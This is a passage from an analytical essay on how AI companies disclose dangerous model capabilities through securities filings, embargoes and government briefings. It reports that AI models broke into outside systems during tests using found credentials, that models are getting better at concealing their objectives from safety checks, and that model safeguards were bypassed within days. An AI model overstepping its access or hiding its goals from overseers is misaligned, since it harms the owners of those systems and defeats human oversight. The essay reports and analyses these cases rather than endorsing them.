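| Form 8-K | Usually four business days after a listed event | Nothing, unless the event is on the form's list |

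Suppose our company discovers the hacking ability in early March, just after filing its annual report. Its next regular report is due around 10 May, and the company may leave the discovery out if it judges that the risks to shareholders have not materially changed. President Trump has proposed replacing quarterly reports with half-yearly ones, which could add three months to the wait.

Form 8-K is much faster, but it covers few of the events that matter here. Since 2023, Item 1.05 of the form has required companies to report material cybersecurity incidents. The item covers break-ins to the company's own systems, so theft of the model could trigger a report, but discovering that the model can break into other people's systems would not. The four-day deadline also starts only when the company decides that the incident is material, which it must do without unreasonable delay.

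### Why a company worth $965 billion could stay private

Anthropic did not have to file any of these SEC reports while it was private. Under section 12(g) of the Securities Exchange Act, a company with more than $10 million in assets must register its shares and start reporting once enough people hold them, regardless of what the shares are worth.

Until 2012 the limit was 500 holders. Google passed it in 2003, and the approaching deadline for filing reports was one reason it went public the next year. Facebook faced the same limit before it went public in 2012. That April, Congress passed the JOBS Act, which raised the limit to 2,000 holders, or 500 who are not accredited investors (people above a certain income or wealth, and most institutions). The Act also excluded employees who receive shares as pay from the count. Strauss and colleagues point out that a special purpose vehicle, which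 pools money from many investors, counts as one shareholder.

Suppose our $500 billion company is private. It has 1,500 accredited investors, 3,000 employees who were paid in shares, and ten pooled vehicles with 400 investors each. Altogether 8,500 people have a stake in it, but the current rule counts only

1,500 + 10 = 1,510 holders,

which is below the limit. With the employees included, as they were before 2012, the count would be 4,510, nine times the old limit. The company can go on raising billions from investors who have negotiated a right to information, while the public gets only what AI laws require and what the company chooses to publish.

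### Anthropic's prospectus

A prospectus is meant for people deciding whether to buy shares, but anyone can read it. SEC staff had Anthropic's confidential draft for nearly five months before the public version came out on 26 October 2026, so they could read any warnings in it first. But their office reviews what companies tell investors and has no role in protecting hospitals from hackers.

SEC policy lets a company keep its drafts confidential until 15 days before its roadshow, and Anthropic's roadshow began 15 days after the public filing. The company must then publish the earlier drafts, so readers can check when each warning first appeared.

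*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that risk factors, or things that could hurt an investment in the company, took up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's S-1. SpaceX used 38 pages for the same purpose. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that some of its staff shared this concern. The company also warned that any single insurer, and perhaps the whole insurance industry, might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

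Some of the disclosures concerned past incidents. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during hacking tests. One used a password it had found to become an administrator, then collected more credentials, changed settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight.

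Anthropic also told investors that its models were getting better at defeating some safety techniques, such as by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment might decline as a result. This makes every other document in this section less reliable, because a system card's reliability depends on the tests behind it.

The prospectus also covered recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor. Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of the company's code and do some of its safety research. The company warned that if the models misbehaved in that work, they could introduce weaknesses into its systems or into the training of later models.

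Anthropic went further when it amended the prospectus on 2 November. It admitted that it had failed to promptly notice large increases in the speed of its research, and said this could happen again, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026). It also said it might soon reach the threshold for dramatic AI-driven progress set out in its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It based this on internal measurements and on what it expected of its next models, and said that no existing model had crossed the threshold.

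The public had already heard the general idea in June, when Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. It said of self-improvement that "we are not there yet", but that it could come sooner than most institutions were prepared for. By November the company was warning that the threshold might be close and admitting that it had missed earlier warning signs. Investors and the public could read this at the same time, 17 days before the shares began trading. But investors had bankers and analysts to read the amendments for them, while most other people would have had to rely on a journalist noticing the new paragraphs.

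### Did Anthropic play down the danger?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, complained in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and "in the passive voice", and treated most problems with its models' alignment as ordinary engineering. Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic wanted credit for a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. The post also described self-improvement as Anthropic's core business plan, since the company expected to lose to its rivals without it.

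Amodei's public statements partly support this complaint. Nolan notes that Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. An investor who reads only that AI "could" pose an existential risk might easily assume the probability is closer to one in a million.

Risk factors have a narrower purpose than a public warning. SEC rules require a company to describe the material risks of buying its shares, so a prospectus treats human extinction mainly as a risk to the shares' value. A company is also liable for false statements in a prospectus, which The State of AI, a small news site, gives as a reason this warning differs from Anthropic's earlier ones. Lawyers would struggle to defend a figure such as 10% in court, because nobody can show how to calculate it. Anthropic's risk factors were still long, at 69,800 words by Axios's count, compared with 15,600 in the prospectus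 of Facebook, now Meta.

Length can also hide a warning, because a reader has to get through a good deal about data centres and debt to reach the four models that broke into real systems. Mowshowitz is probably right about the tone, but the legal rules explain much of it, and they also give investors some protection against vagueness. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit allowed shareholders to sue Google's parent, Alphabet, for presenting a security failure as a possibility when the company had already found one. Anthropic therefore had a strong legal reason to include its past incidents, whatever it thought about publicity.

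The prospectus is best read as the account Anthropic was prepared to defend in court, and is less useful as a guide to how worried the company was. IT之家 also reports the sceptics' point that a prospectus advertises the company, and that an AI that can improve itself is attractive to investors.

Readers also can't rely on the SEC to check the claims. Anthropic had to state on the cover that the SEC had not judged whether the prospectus was accurate. The cover also states that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects. But Delaware law requires such a company to report on its public benefit only to its shareholders, at least every two years, and only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the balancing duty.

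### When the accounts conflict

Pao and colleagues use the term "dual misrepresentation risk" for the risk a company takes when its reports under AI laws don't match what it tells investors or customers. It could then be accused of breaking both an AI law and securities or consumer law. SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, or 0.0002% of our company's value. A securities lawsuit could cost far more, because investors can claim their losses.

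The main precedent involves self-driving cars. In October 2023 a car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, although the law required the company to tell regulators what had happened. The public got the full account only after California suspended Cruise's permit. Investors sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge in Michigan let key claims proceed. The judge compared Cruise's public statements with the regulatory record and found the differences large enough to support an allegation that the company had knowingly or recklessly misled investors.

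The judge also ruled that investors could not sue over Cruise's description of its cars as "fully driverless", which a reasonable person would take to mean that nobody was behind the wheel. But they could sue over "Level 4 autonomy", because an engineering standard defines the term and the cars could be measured against it. An AI company makes a similarly testable claim when it tells investors that its model is below the "critical" level for hacking in the company's safety framework.

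A company's statements can also differ in scope. Pao and colleagues imagine a chief executive who tells investors that the company has robust incident reporting for all the AI systems its customers build, when its transparency report covers only one family of models. Adding words such as "all" or "fully" to a vague reassurance makes it a claim that somebody can disprove.

But someone has to see both accounts to compare them, and the Cal OES summaries and funding decks are both confidential. In an American securities case, investors usually can't demand internal documents until a judge has refused to dismiss their lawsuit, so they may never find the document that would have supported it. State officials are better placed, since they have the summary and can read the prospectus. But they don't see the deck unless it leaks, as Anthropic's did in 2023, or they obtain it in an investigation.

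### A funding deck and a state filing

Suppose our company is still private and raising money in March. In its funding deck, it reports that the new model broke into 80% of the well-defended networks in a test. Two weeks later, it sends Cal OES its quarterly summary of the risks from internal use, where it reports the success rate as 15%.

Both figures can be correct. If the model has a 15% chance of succeeding at each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is

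1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.80.

The investors got the result for ten attempts, while the state got the result for one. The company has an incentive to report the results this way because investors put money into powerful models and regulators give less attention to weak ones.

The state has more reason to complain than the investors. Real attackers can usually try again, so 80% is closer to the danger a hospital faces, unless its staff notice the first failure and block further attempts. An official who read "15%" might reasonably have put off a warning. The investors could complain too, if they took 80% to mean that the model nearly always works and valued the company accordingly. Each group could use the document given to the other as evidence that the company knew its figure was misleading.

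The obvious solution is to give both audiences both figures and explain how the test worked. Pao and colleagues recommend something similar, with a shared vocabulary for all of a company's statements and a written record of the basis for each claim. But they also advise companies to use plain, nontechnical language in public, because courts are less likely to measure it against a legal or industry definition. That is sensible legal advice, but it could leave the public worse informed, since a company can make its accounts consistent by being equally vague in all of them.

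### A filing for AI incidents

Strauss and colleagues want to use securities law to get companies to disclose more of this information. They collected 7,856 Form 8-K filings that mentioned AI, from 1,741 companies, between November 2022 and September 2025. Almost all concerned commercial matters such as partnerships, computing contracts and financial results, and hardly any dealt with safety. An AI model rated the tone of the filings with enough text as positive in 4,952 cases, negative in 1,367 and neutral in 1,121. Amazon, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Google together made only 56 of the filings, or 0.7% of the total.

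These numbers show that investors rarely hear about AI risks through Form 8-K, but they don't measure how much companies are hiding. The form exists largely to announce deals and results, and filings about other technologies might be just as positive. A count of known AI failures that companies left out of their filings would be stronger evidence of concealment.

The proposal has two main parts. The first would add an item to Form 8-K for material AI incidents, such as a model that misprices loans or an outage that interrupts a service. It would be modelled on the 2023 cybersecurity item and accompanied by a standing section on AI in the annual report. The second would make it harder for large companies to stay private. When counting a company's shareholders, the SEC would include the people behind pooled vehicles and more of the employees who own shares. Companies would also have to start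 reporting once they had raised a set amount privately, such as $1 billion, or had 250 shareholders. Anthropic raised $65 billion in its May 2026 round.

A rule requiring listed companies to report incidents applies only when the business is harmed, so it would not have covered Mythos in February 2026. It would have covered the withdrawal of Fable 5 in June if Anthropic had been listed, but customers had already noticed that the model was gone. Three business days after Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked, OpenAI admitted that its agent was responsible. A four-day deadline would therefore have helped only if OpenAI had known this earlier.

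A public filing can also help attackers, who might read about a weakness before anyone has fixed it. The cybersecurity item therefore lets the US Attorney General delay a filing that would endanger national security or public safety, and an AI item would need the same exception.

Another objection is that companies might respond with more boilerplate. Strauss and colleagues themselves cite an analysis in which 56% of Fortune 500 companies listed AI as a risk in their annual reports, and a separate study that found such disclosures superficial. They expect that guidance with concrete examples, backed by prosecutions, will help, as it seems to have done for cybersecurity.

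Ending the exemption for large private companies would probably make more difference, since it would give the public regular reports from companies that now choose what to publish about their business. It would also impose costs on many firms that have nothing to do with AI. A limit of 250 shareholders could catch quite small firms, but a high threshold based on money raised would spare most of them. Critics also worry, as Mills notes in discussing Anthropic, that shareholders in a listed company will press it to put capability ahead of safety. That concern applies less here, because a company can be required to file reports without listing its shares on an exchange.

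## Embargoes

Under an embargo, a company tells some people its news early on condition that they keep it secret until an agreed date. Scientific journals do this every week, sending reporters new papers a few days ahead so they can write accurate articles. An AI company that has found a dangerous capability can do the same with software makers, hospitals or officials, so they can prepare before criminals hear of it.

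Suppose our $500 billion company finds on 1 March that its model can break into a widely used firewall. It tells the firewall's maker, which can repair the flaw, and the 19 hospitals and power companies that an attack would hurt most. All 20 agree to use the information only to protect their systems and to tell nobody else until 1 June, when the company will publish it. If word leaks before then, the company will publish the repair instructions at once, because attackers who heard the rumour will already be looking for the flaw.

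Under an embargo, a company shares a finding privately and commits to a date for telling the public. It makes no such commitment if it keeps the finding secret forever, or if it tells an investor under a confidentiality agreement with no end date. The public learns late under an embargo, but can then ask whom the company told and why.

Every extra recipient can protect more systems but is also one more possible leak. If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking in any month, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 stay silent for three months is

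0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.55.

With 200 recipients, the chance that nothing leaks is 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.002. So a company that wants to warn 200 organisations should expect a leak and have its public warning ready on the first day.

### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

Software researchers have long used embargoes. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, someone who finds a flaw tells those who can fix it, gives them a deadline and then tells the public. Without a deadline, a software maker might put off a repair that brings in no money. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports from researchers to companies, normally allows 45 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in many companies' products, allows 90 days, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw.

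Strict deadlines cause disputes. In January 2015 Google published a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft planned to release the fix, because Google's 90-day deadline had passed. Microsoft accused Google of wanting a "gotcha" moment and said that customers might suffer. But if Google had waited, other software makers would have had reason to ask for extensions too.

A 90-day embargo works better for a single software flaw than for a model's ability to find flaws. The software's owner can usually repair a single flaw, and publishing it then does little harm to anyone who has installed the repair. Nobody can repair all the world's software in 90 days, and the model will be just as good at hacking when the embargo ends. An embargo on the ability can only give defenders time to use the model before attackers have something similar.

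### Meltdown and Spectre

The best-known embargo of this kind, which went wrong in several ways, covered the processor flaws Meltdown and Spectre. Modern processors save time by predicting which instructions will come next and running them early. In 2017 several groups of researchers found that a malicious program could use the traces of wrong predictions to read passwords and other secrets from a computer's memory. Nearly every computer had at least one of these flaws.

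Google told the chip makers Intel, AMD and Arm about the Spectre processor flaw on 1 June 2017. The companies eventually agreed to publish on 9 January 2018, more than seven months later, because the repairs required changes to operating systems, cloud services and the processors' code.

Before the Meltdown and Spectre processor flaws became public, Intel told a small group of large customers about them. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2018 that the group included the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba but not the US government. The Department of Homeland Security learned of the flaws from the news. Intel later told Congress that it had not informed the government earlier because it had seen no sign of anyone exploiting the flaws. This was a weak reason, since an embargo is meant to allow preparation before anyone exploits them. Google's parent, Alphabet, told Congress that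 it had left the decision about telling officials to Intel, an arrangement that let each company assume another would do it.

There is no evidence that Lenovo or Alibaba passed the information to the Chinese government. Since 2021, however, China has required makers of network products to report flaws in those products to a ministry within two days. If a company repeated Intel's choice today, the Chinese government could learn of a flaw long before the US government did.

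The secret came out six days early. Linux developers work in public, and outsiders noticed them rushing through a large change with little explanation. An AMD engineer's message in late December hinted at the reason. The Register, a technology news site, pieced the story together on 2 January, and the companies published the details the next day. Smaller cloud providers that Intel had not told then had only days to make repairs that Amazon, Google and Microsoft had been working on for months.

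Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, had sold about $39 million of Intel shares on 29 November, keeping only the 250,000 shares the company required him to own. He sold under a trading plan, which lets executives schedule sales in advance if they have no material inside information when they set it up. But he had adopted the plan on 30 October, five months after Google reported the flaws to Intel. Intel said the sale was unrelated to the flaws.

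Krzanich received about $44 a share, and the price was still slightly above that two days after the news, so he doesn't seem to have avoided a loss. No regulator is known to have charged him. Since 2023 the SEC has made executives wait at least 90 days between adopting a plan and trading under it. Under that rule he could not have sold before 28 January, by which time the news would have been public.

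### Project Glasswing's terms

Project Glasswing gave its first members a head start of about nine weeks. They got Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and the public got Fable 5, a version with safeguards, on 9 June. The about 150 organisations that joined on 2 June had a head start of only a week. Anthropic meant the safeguards to extend defenders' advantage, but Amazon's researchers found a way around them within two days.

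Members at first had to keep what they found confidential. Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone’s on notice*, citing a Wall Street Journal report, says they had asked for this themselves. A bank would understandably not want its customers to hear that an AI had found security flaws in its systems. But banks use much of the same software, so one bank's silence could leave the others exposed. Representative Josh Gottheimer wrote in a letter that no organisation should be "contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent risks.

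Anthropic loosened the terms while the programme still had about 50 members, allowing them to share findings with other companies' security teams, regulators and the public. A spokeswoman said Anthropic had adapted the agreements as the programme matured. The original terms had been closer to a confidentiality agreement than to an embargo, at least for members' own findings. The new terms allowed, but did not require, a bank in the programme to share what it found with a water company outside it.

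A researcher who reports a flaw can usually publish it 90 days later. For a flaw reported on 7 April, that meant 6 July. Tech Brew points out that a model as fast as Mythos creates far more of these deadlines than human researchers do. If its users report 900 flaws evenly over three months, about ten deadlines a day will expire, starting 90 days after the first report. A large company can hire more engineers, but the volunteers who maintain a small open-source project may have to choose which flaws will still be unfixed when attackers can read about them. People who report flaws could reduce the problem by sending a tested fix with each report and staggering the deadlines by how dangerous the flaws are.

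### The PHP leak of October 2026

An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026) reported that PHP's developers released urgent fixes on 21 October for two critical flaws that security researchers had found with the help of OpenAI and Google models.

Word had leaked early. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites because many people feared attackers using AI would move faster than the fixes. SC Media UK reported that by 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but it had no reports of mass attacks.

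Even a vague rumour that PHP has a serious flaw is dangerous, because an attacker who hears it can point a model at PHP instead of at a thousand other programs. Website owners who hear it can do little but limit access or wait for a fix. Publishing the fix doesn't end the danger, because anyone can compare the old code with the new to see what changed. AI makes that comparison faster, so website owners have less time to install a fix than they did when the 90-day custom began.

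### Sharing among rival companies

AI companies also warn each other. In March 2025 members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed an agreement to share information about flaws in AI models, threats such as attempts to steal them, and "capabilities of concern", which include the ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the first participants as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

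Three of those six are also large investors in one of the others, so a warning from Anthropic, for example, also reaches its investors Amazon and Google. The agreement limits them to nine uses of the information listed by the Forum, such as improving safeguards and testing models. These do not include deciding whether to buy more shares. This protection depends on each company keeping its safety staff apart from the people who manage its investments.

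The scheme has no public deadline for members to tell everyone else, so it is ongoing confidential sharing rather than an embargo. In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum was still exploring how to share information with governments, so its members could learn of a rival's dangerous capability before any official did, unless the rival told officials separately. The Forum reports that the scheme's first year led to "concrete safety and security improvements" but gives no count of warnings and no examples that outsiders could check.

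The Forum also warns that companies will share less if sharing triggers a legal duty to report. This is a drawback of the rule suggested earlier, which would require a company that tells any investor about a dangerous capability to tell an agency the same day. A company might respond by telling its rivals nothing. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft are the kind of recipients the rule is meant to cover, and requiring a short confidential notice to one agency would probably do less harm than exempting them.

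### The cryptography findings

The hardest case so far concerns mathematics. When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers agree on a secret key without having communicated before. They rely on problems that are easy to set but very hard to solve. RSA uses the problem of finding two large prime numbers from their product, and elliptic-curve cryptography uses a different one. A large quantum computer could solve both, so governments and companies have begun moving to "post-quantum" systems built on different mathematics.

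Anthropic published its first discoveries in cryptography openly. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature system, and on a weakened version of AES, the most common method of encrypting data. Neither attack threatened a system in use, so Anthropic had little reason to withhold them.

Other findings did affect systems in use. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had "promptly" told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of the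 discoveries.

Officials seem to have known for months. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the matter had been "brewing since summer" in private talks. Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the NSA and the government's AI testing centre about unexpectedly fast progress. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

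The government then asked the companies to stop. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays the New York Times' account that the NSA wanted any further work confined to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. The request came before rumours of a breakthrough spread online and was some weeks old by early December. VandeHei could not establish whether every company complied, and the joint statement announced no pause.

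Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. A theft would be worse than in most embargoes because software updates can't repair a mathematical weakness. Everyone has to replace the affected systems, which takes years. The federal deadline for doing so had already moved from 2035 to 2030, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to convert their systems by mid-2027.

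But nobody can stop the rest of the world from doing mathematics. The cryptographer Matt Blaze (2026) wrote that "we can't declare a moratorium on breaking ciphers", since the field improves through inconvenient discoveries. The joint statement cites a similar argument by Shafi Goldwasser, another leading cryptographer. Waiting is also harmful in a way that it isn't with an ordinary software flaw. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, so a hospital that converts its systems in 2028 can't protect records that somebody copied in 2026.

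The NSA is also an awkward first recipient because it both breaks and protects codes. It reportedly used a flaw in Windows for more than five years before telling Microsoft in 2017. By then, thieves had obtained its tool for exploiting the flaw. They published the tool that April, and in May criminals used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. This time the public warning came much sooner. On 2 December the NSA told operators of classified systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, earlier than the companies had expected, according to VandeHei.

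The agencies did not name the systems at risk, and it is hard to tell people which systems to change without revealing which ones are weak. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, confirmed that "we were briefed on something" and advised people to assume that it affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, concluded from the wording of the NSA's advice that the common 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought, but that RSA might be fine for now. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) includes both reactions, among others.

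In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complained that the experts who knew more were, as he understood it, sworn to secrecy, and that they risked losing access to the most important event of their careers if they spoke. NIST, which sets the civilian standards, had published one short statement that named no algorithms. That left the public with guesses from people like Valsorda, who may be right but had not seen the findings.

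The companies have disclosed that the weaknesses exist but have set no date for publishing the rest. They may have good reasons, since replacing the affected systems will take years. But their secrecy about the methods is open-ended, rather than an embargo, until they set a date or at least a condition for publication, such as most browsers and banks having converted.

Companies that embargo a report could still make themselves accountable for the timing. A cryptographic hash turns a document into a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters a word. If Anthropic had published the hash of its first report to the NSA on the day it sent it, outsiders would have learned nothing about the attack, but Anthropic could later have published the report and proved that it existed by that date.

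### Rumours while Anthropic's shares traded

Anthropic listed on 19 November, so its shares were trading during the last weeks of secrecy. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* describes vague posts by AI company employees and researchers who claimed to have seen the findings. The German financial article *Anthropic-Aktie im Aufwind* (2026) attributes one cryptic post to a security engineer at Anthropic. Tangermann's *Anthropic Preparing Announcement About Its Encryption Discovery* (2026) reports that Elon Musk also said he had heard from "a few people" that an AI lab could break RSA-2048, a common version of RSA.

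| Date | What the public heard | Anthropic's share price |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 27 November | No official word | $91.88 at the close |
| Weekend | Rumours that a lab had broken RSA-2048 | No trading |
| Monday 30 November | Anthropic's training delay in the morning; papers on lattice cryptography in the evening | $106.45 at the close |
| Wednesday 2 December | US agencies confirmed that AI companies had found weaknesses | |
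| Thursday 3 December | British officials confirmed an undisclosed discovery | Up to $123.18 |
| Saturday 5 December | Joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI | No trading |

The Thursday peak, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026), was 34% above the previous Friday's close. The rumours explain only part of that rise, because investors were also reacting to the training delay and the market was rising. Four days of trading in one company's shares are not enough to separate these causes. Weaker internet security also seems an odd reason for the shares to rise, but investors may have taken the company's discovery of the weakness as evidence of how strong its unreleased models were.

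The lattice papers, which concerned possible long-term weaknesses in the new post-quantum standards, added to the confusion. *Anthropic Just Released the Results That Had the Cybersecurity World Sweating Bullets* (Tangermann, 2026) concluded on 1 December that there had been little to worry about. The next day the agencies confirmed that there was a real secret. Otto then connected their warning with the lattice papers, which the joint statement later called unrelated. A hospital manager following the news could reasonably have decided that the new standards were the problem and put off adopting them, the opposite of what the NSA wanted.

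A person who knew the truth on that Friday could have traded on it if no duty forbade it, and so could someone who had heard only the exaggerated version. Bitcoin holders also had reason to pay attention, because bitcoin relies on a 256-bit elliptic curve. Tsai quotes a report that four wallets untouched since bitcoin's first year each moved 50 coins to newer addresses within hours of the official warning.

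The public record supports the claim that officials knew before the public, but it doesn't show which investors heard early. Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed a statement supporting the NSA's advice on the day it came out, so they probably knew something beforehand. Google had also been reporting its own progress to the government. But the documents don't show when Anthropic told Amazon anything, or how much.

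### What a listed company may keep back

A listed American company can usually keep a discovery like this secret without special permission. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements, though a half-truth can. Anthropic could decline to discuss the rumours, but it could not safely have said that the lattice papers fully explained them, and there is no sign that it did.

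Nasdaq's listing rules are stricter than federal law. They require prompt disclosure of material news except in unusual circumstances, and a company may have to make a clear announcement when rumours move its share price. A national-security request may well qualify as an unusual circumstance. Nasdaq can halt trading in a company's shares or begin delisting them, but investors generally can't sue over violations of its rules.

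A company that withholds information takes a greater legal risk when it sells new shares than when it stays silent between sales. Anthropic sold about $81 billion of new shares in November, months after the talks with the government began. Buyers can sue if a prospectus omits a fact that the rules require, or one whose omission makes another statement misleading. Whether the cryptography work was such a fact depends partly on how far it had progressed by November, and the companies have not disclosed the dates of that work.

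Three American rules deal directly with national security:

- SEC rules forbid companies to include classified information in their filings. The company files a statement from the responsible agency instead. But a private company's own discovery doesn't become classified just because it tells the NSA, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said that the findings are classified.
- Under section 13(b)(3) of the Securities Exchange Act, the head of a security agency with presidential authority can give a company a written directive that protects it from certain duties to keep accurate books. This does not excuse it from the law against fraud.
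- The US Attorney General can delay a Form 8-K report of a cyberattack that would endanger national security or public safety. The first delay lasts up to 30 days, and the Attorney General can add another 30, then a final 60 in extraordinary national-security cases, for a total of 120. Anything longer needs an order from the SEC.

AT&T was the first company known to delay disclosure with the Attorney General's approval. It learned in April 2024 that hackers had copied call and text records of nearly all its mobile customers. The Justice Department approved delays in May and June, so investors who bought AT&T shares in June did not know about the theft. AT&T reported it on 12 July, 84 days after learning of it.

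The delay would not have covered the cryptography findings, because the form concerns attacks on a company's own systems. But if somebody stole the findings from Anthropic, the company could ask to delay disclosing the theft for up to 120 days. The public would not know about the theft during that time, even though the thief would already know about the weakness.

None of these rules lets insiders trade while the company stays silent, and they don't cover everything the government might want hidden. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and he likens this to a secret regulatory regime. A rejection could cost a company a lot of expected revenue. If our company had to withdraw a model, its managers might be unable to trade its shares for months and unable to explain why.

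### Evidence that embargoed news leaks into prices

Economists have looked for leaks by studying trading before scheduled announcements. American economic figures, such as those on jobs and inflation, come out at a fixed minute, so any earlier price movement in the direction that matches the news is suspicious. *Price Drift before U.S. Macroeconomic News* (Kurov, Sancetta and colleagues, 2019) examined 21 announcements that regularly move markets. For seven of them, prices began to move in the right direction about 30 minutes early. On average, about half of the price change came before the release.

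Leaks are one possible cause, and better forecasting is another. For example, a hedge fund might forecast retail sales well by counting cars in shopping-centre car parks. Kurov and colleagues thought that a combination of the two was likely.

Bernile, Hu and Tang (2016), in *Can Information Be Locked Up?*, came closer to isolating leaks. Reporters used to receive the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions a few minutes early under embargo. During those minutes, but not before them, traders tended to buy stock-index futures when the market was about to rise and sell them when it was about to fall. Bernile, Hu and Tang estimated the traders' profits at between $14 million and $256 million. They found no such pattern while reporters held embargoed figures on jobs, inflation and economic growth, which suggests that a well-run embargo can work.

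A cleaner test comes from a series of thefts between 2010 and 2015, when hackers broke into the companies that distribute press releases, stole unpublished earnings announcements and sold them to traders. The SEC estimated the profits at more than $100 million. Akey, Grégoire and Martineau (2022), in *Price Revelation from Insider Trading*, found that this trading put 15% more of the earnings news into share prices before the announcements. If the same happened before news that moved our company's value by $50 billion, $7.5 billion of that change would come before the announcement.

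Those secrets lasted for minutes or hours, while an AI embargo may last for months. The recipients are also more varied, and a hospital's engineers may never have had to think about insider trading. Early trading would be much harder for researchers to detect, because news about a model has no fixed release minute and no agreed forecast to compare it with. A company running an embargo could ask each recipient for a list of everyone who knows, bar those people from trading the affected shares until publication, and check unusual options trades against the list afterwards. It would also need to apply these rules to its own staff and ban them from posting cryptic hints.

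## The arguments for putting each audience first

An AI company is largely free under the law to choose whom it tells first about a dangerous capability, so the choice is mostly a moral one. The closest literature is a long debate about the ethics of insider trading, which also concerns people who know something valuable before others do.

### Investors

One argument for telling investors first starts from ownership:

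1. Shareholders own the company and bear its losses.
2. People who will bear a loss have the first claim to hear about it.
3. A dangerous capability can cause the company heavy losses.
4. So the company should tell its shareholders first.

Premise 2 works against the conclusion because shareholders aren't the only people who bear the losses. In the earlier example of a 1-in-10,000 risk of a $10 trillion accident, the expected loss was $50 million for shareholders and $1 billion for everyone else. If bearing a loss gives people a claim to hear about the risk, everyone else has a stronger claim than shareholders.

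A defender of the argument could reply that managers work for shareholders, not for everyone else. Moore (1990), in *What is Really Unethical About Insider Trading?*, accepts that shareholders have a right to managers who act in their interest. But managers can do that without telling shareholders anything first, and an early warning to hospitals may save the company from expensive lawsuits. Ownership also gives a nurse with ten shares the same kind of claim as a fund with ten million, so it can't justify a private briefing for the fund.

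There is a better argument when the company is raising money:

1. Investors can't sensibly decide whether to buy shares, or at what price, without knowing what they are buying.
2. A seller who knows of a serious fault that the buyer can't see should volunteer it.
3. A company raising money is a seller, and a dangerous capability may be a serious fault.
4. So the company should tell investors before they pay.

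Strudler (2009), in *The Moral Problem in Insider Trading*, supports premise 2 by arguing that an owner who sells a house without mentioning its cracked foundation does wrong, even without lying. But Strudler also thinks people in business may keep some secrets. For example, someone buying land for a Disney theme park needn't tell the last homeowner on the site who the buyer is, because the homeowner could then demand an enormous price.

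An AI company's test results differ from Disney's plans, though the company might claim otherwise. Disney is hiding how much it wants the land, while the company would be hiding a fault in what it is selling. The Delaware judge William Allen (1993) argues similarly in *Professor Scheppele's Middle Way* that ordinary honesty requires candour when a company sells new shares, because buyers have to rely on what it reports, much as in a face-to-face sale.

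This argument succeeds, but it only supports telling investors by a certain date, not telling them first. If a funding round closes on the 10th, the company should tell investors by the 9th. It can still tell a government on the 1st, or postpone the round until it has told the government.

Henry Manne, an American law professor, defended a much wider freedom. His 1966 book on insider trading, which Manne, in *Insider Trading and Property Rights in New Information*, credits with setting the agenda for later debate, argued that companies should be able to let insiders trade. Applied to a dangerous capability, the argument would run like this:

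1. A company owns the information it produces.
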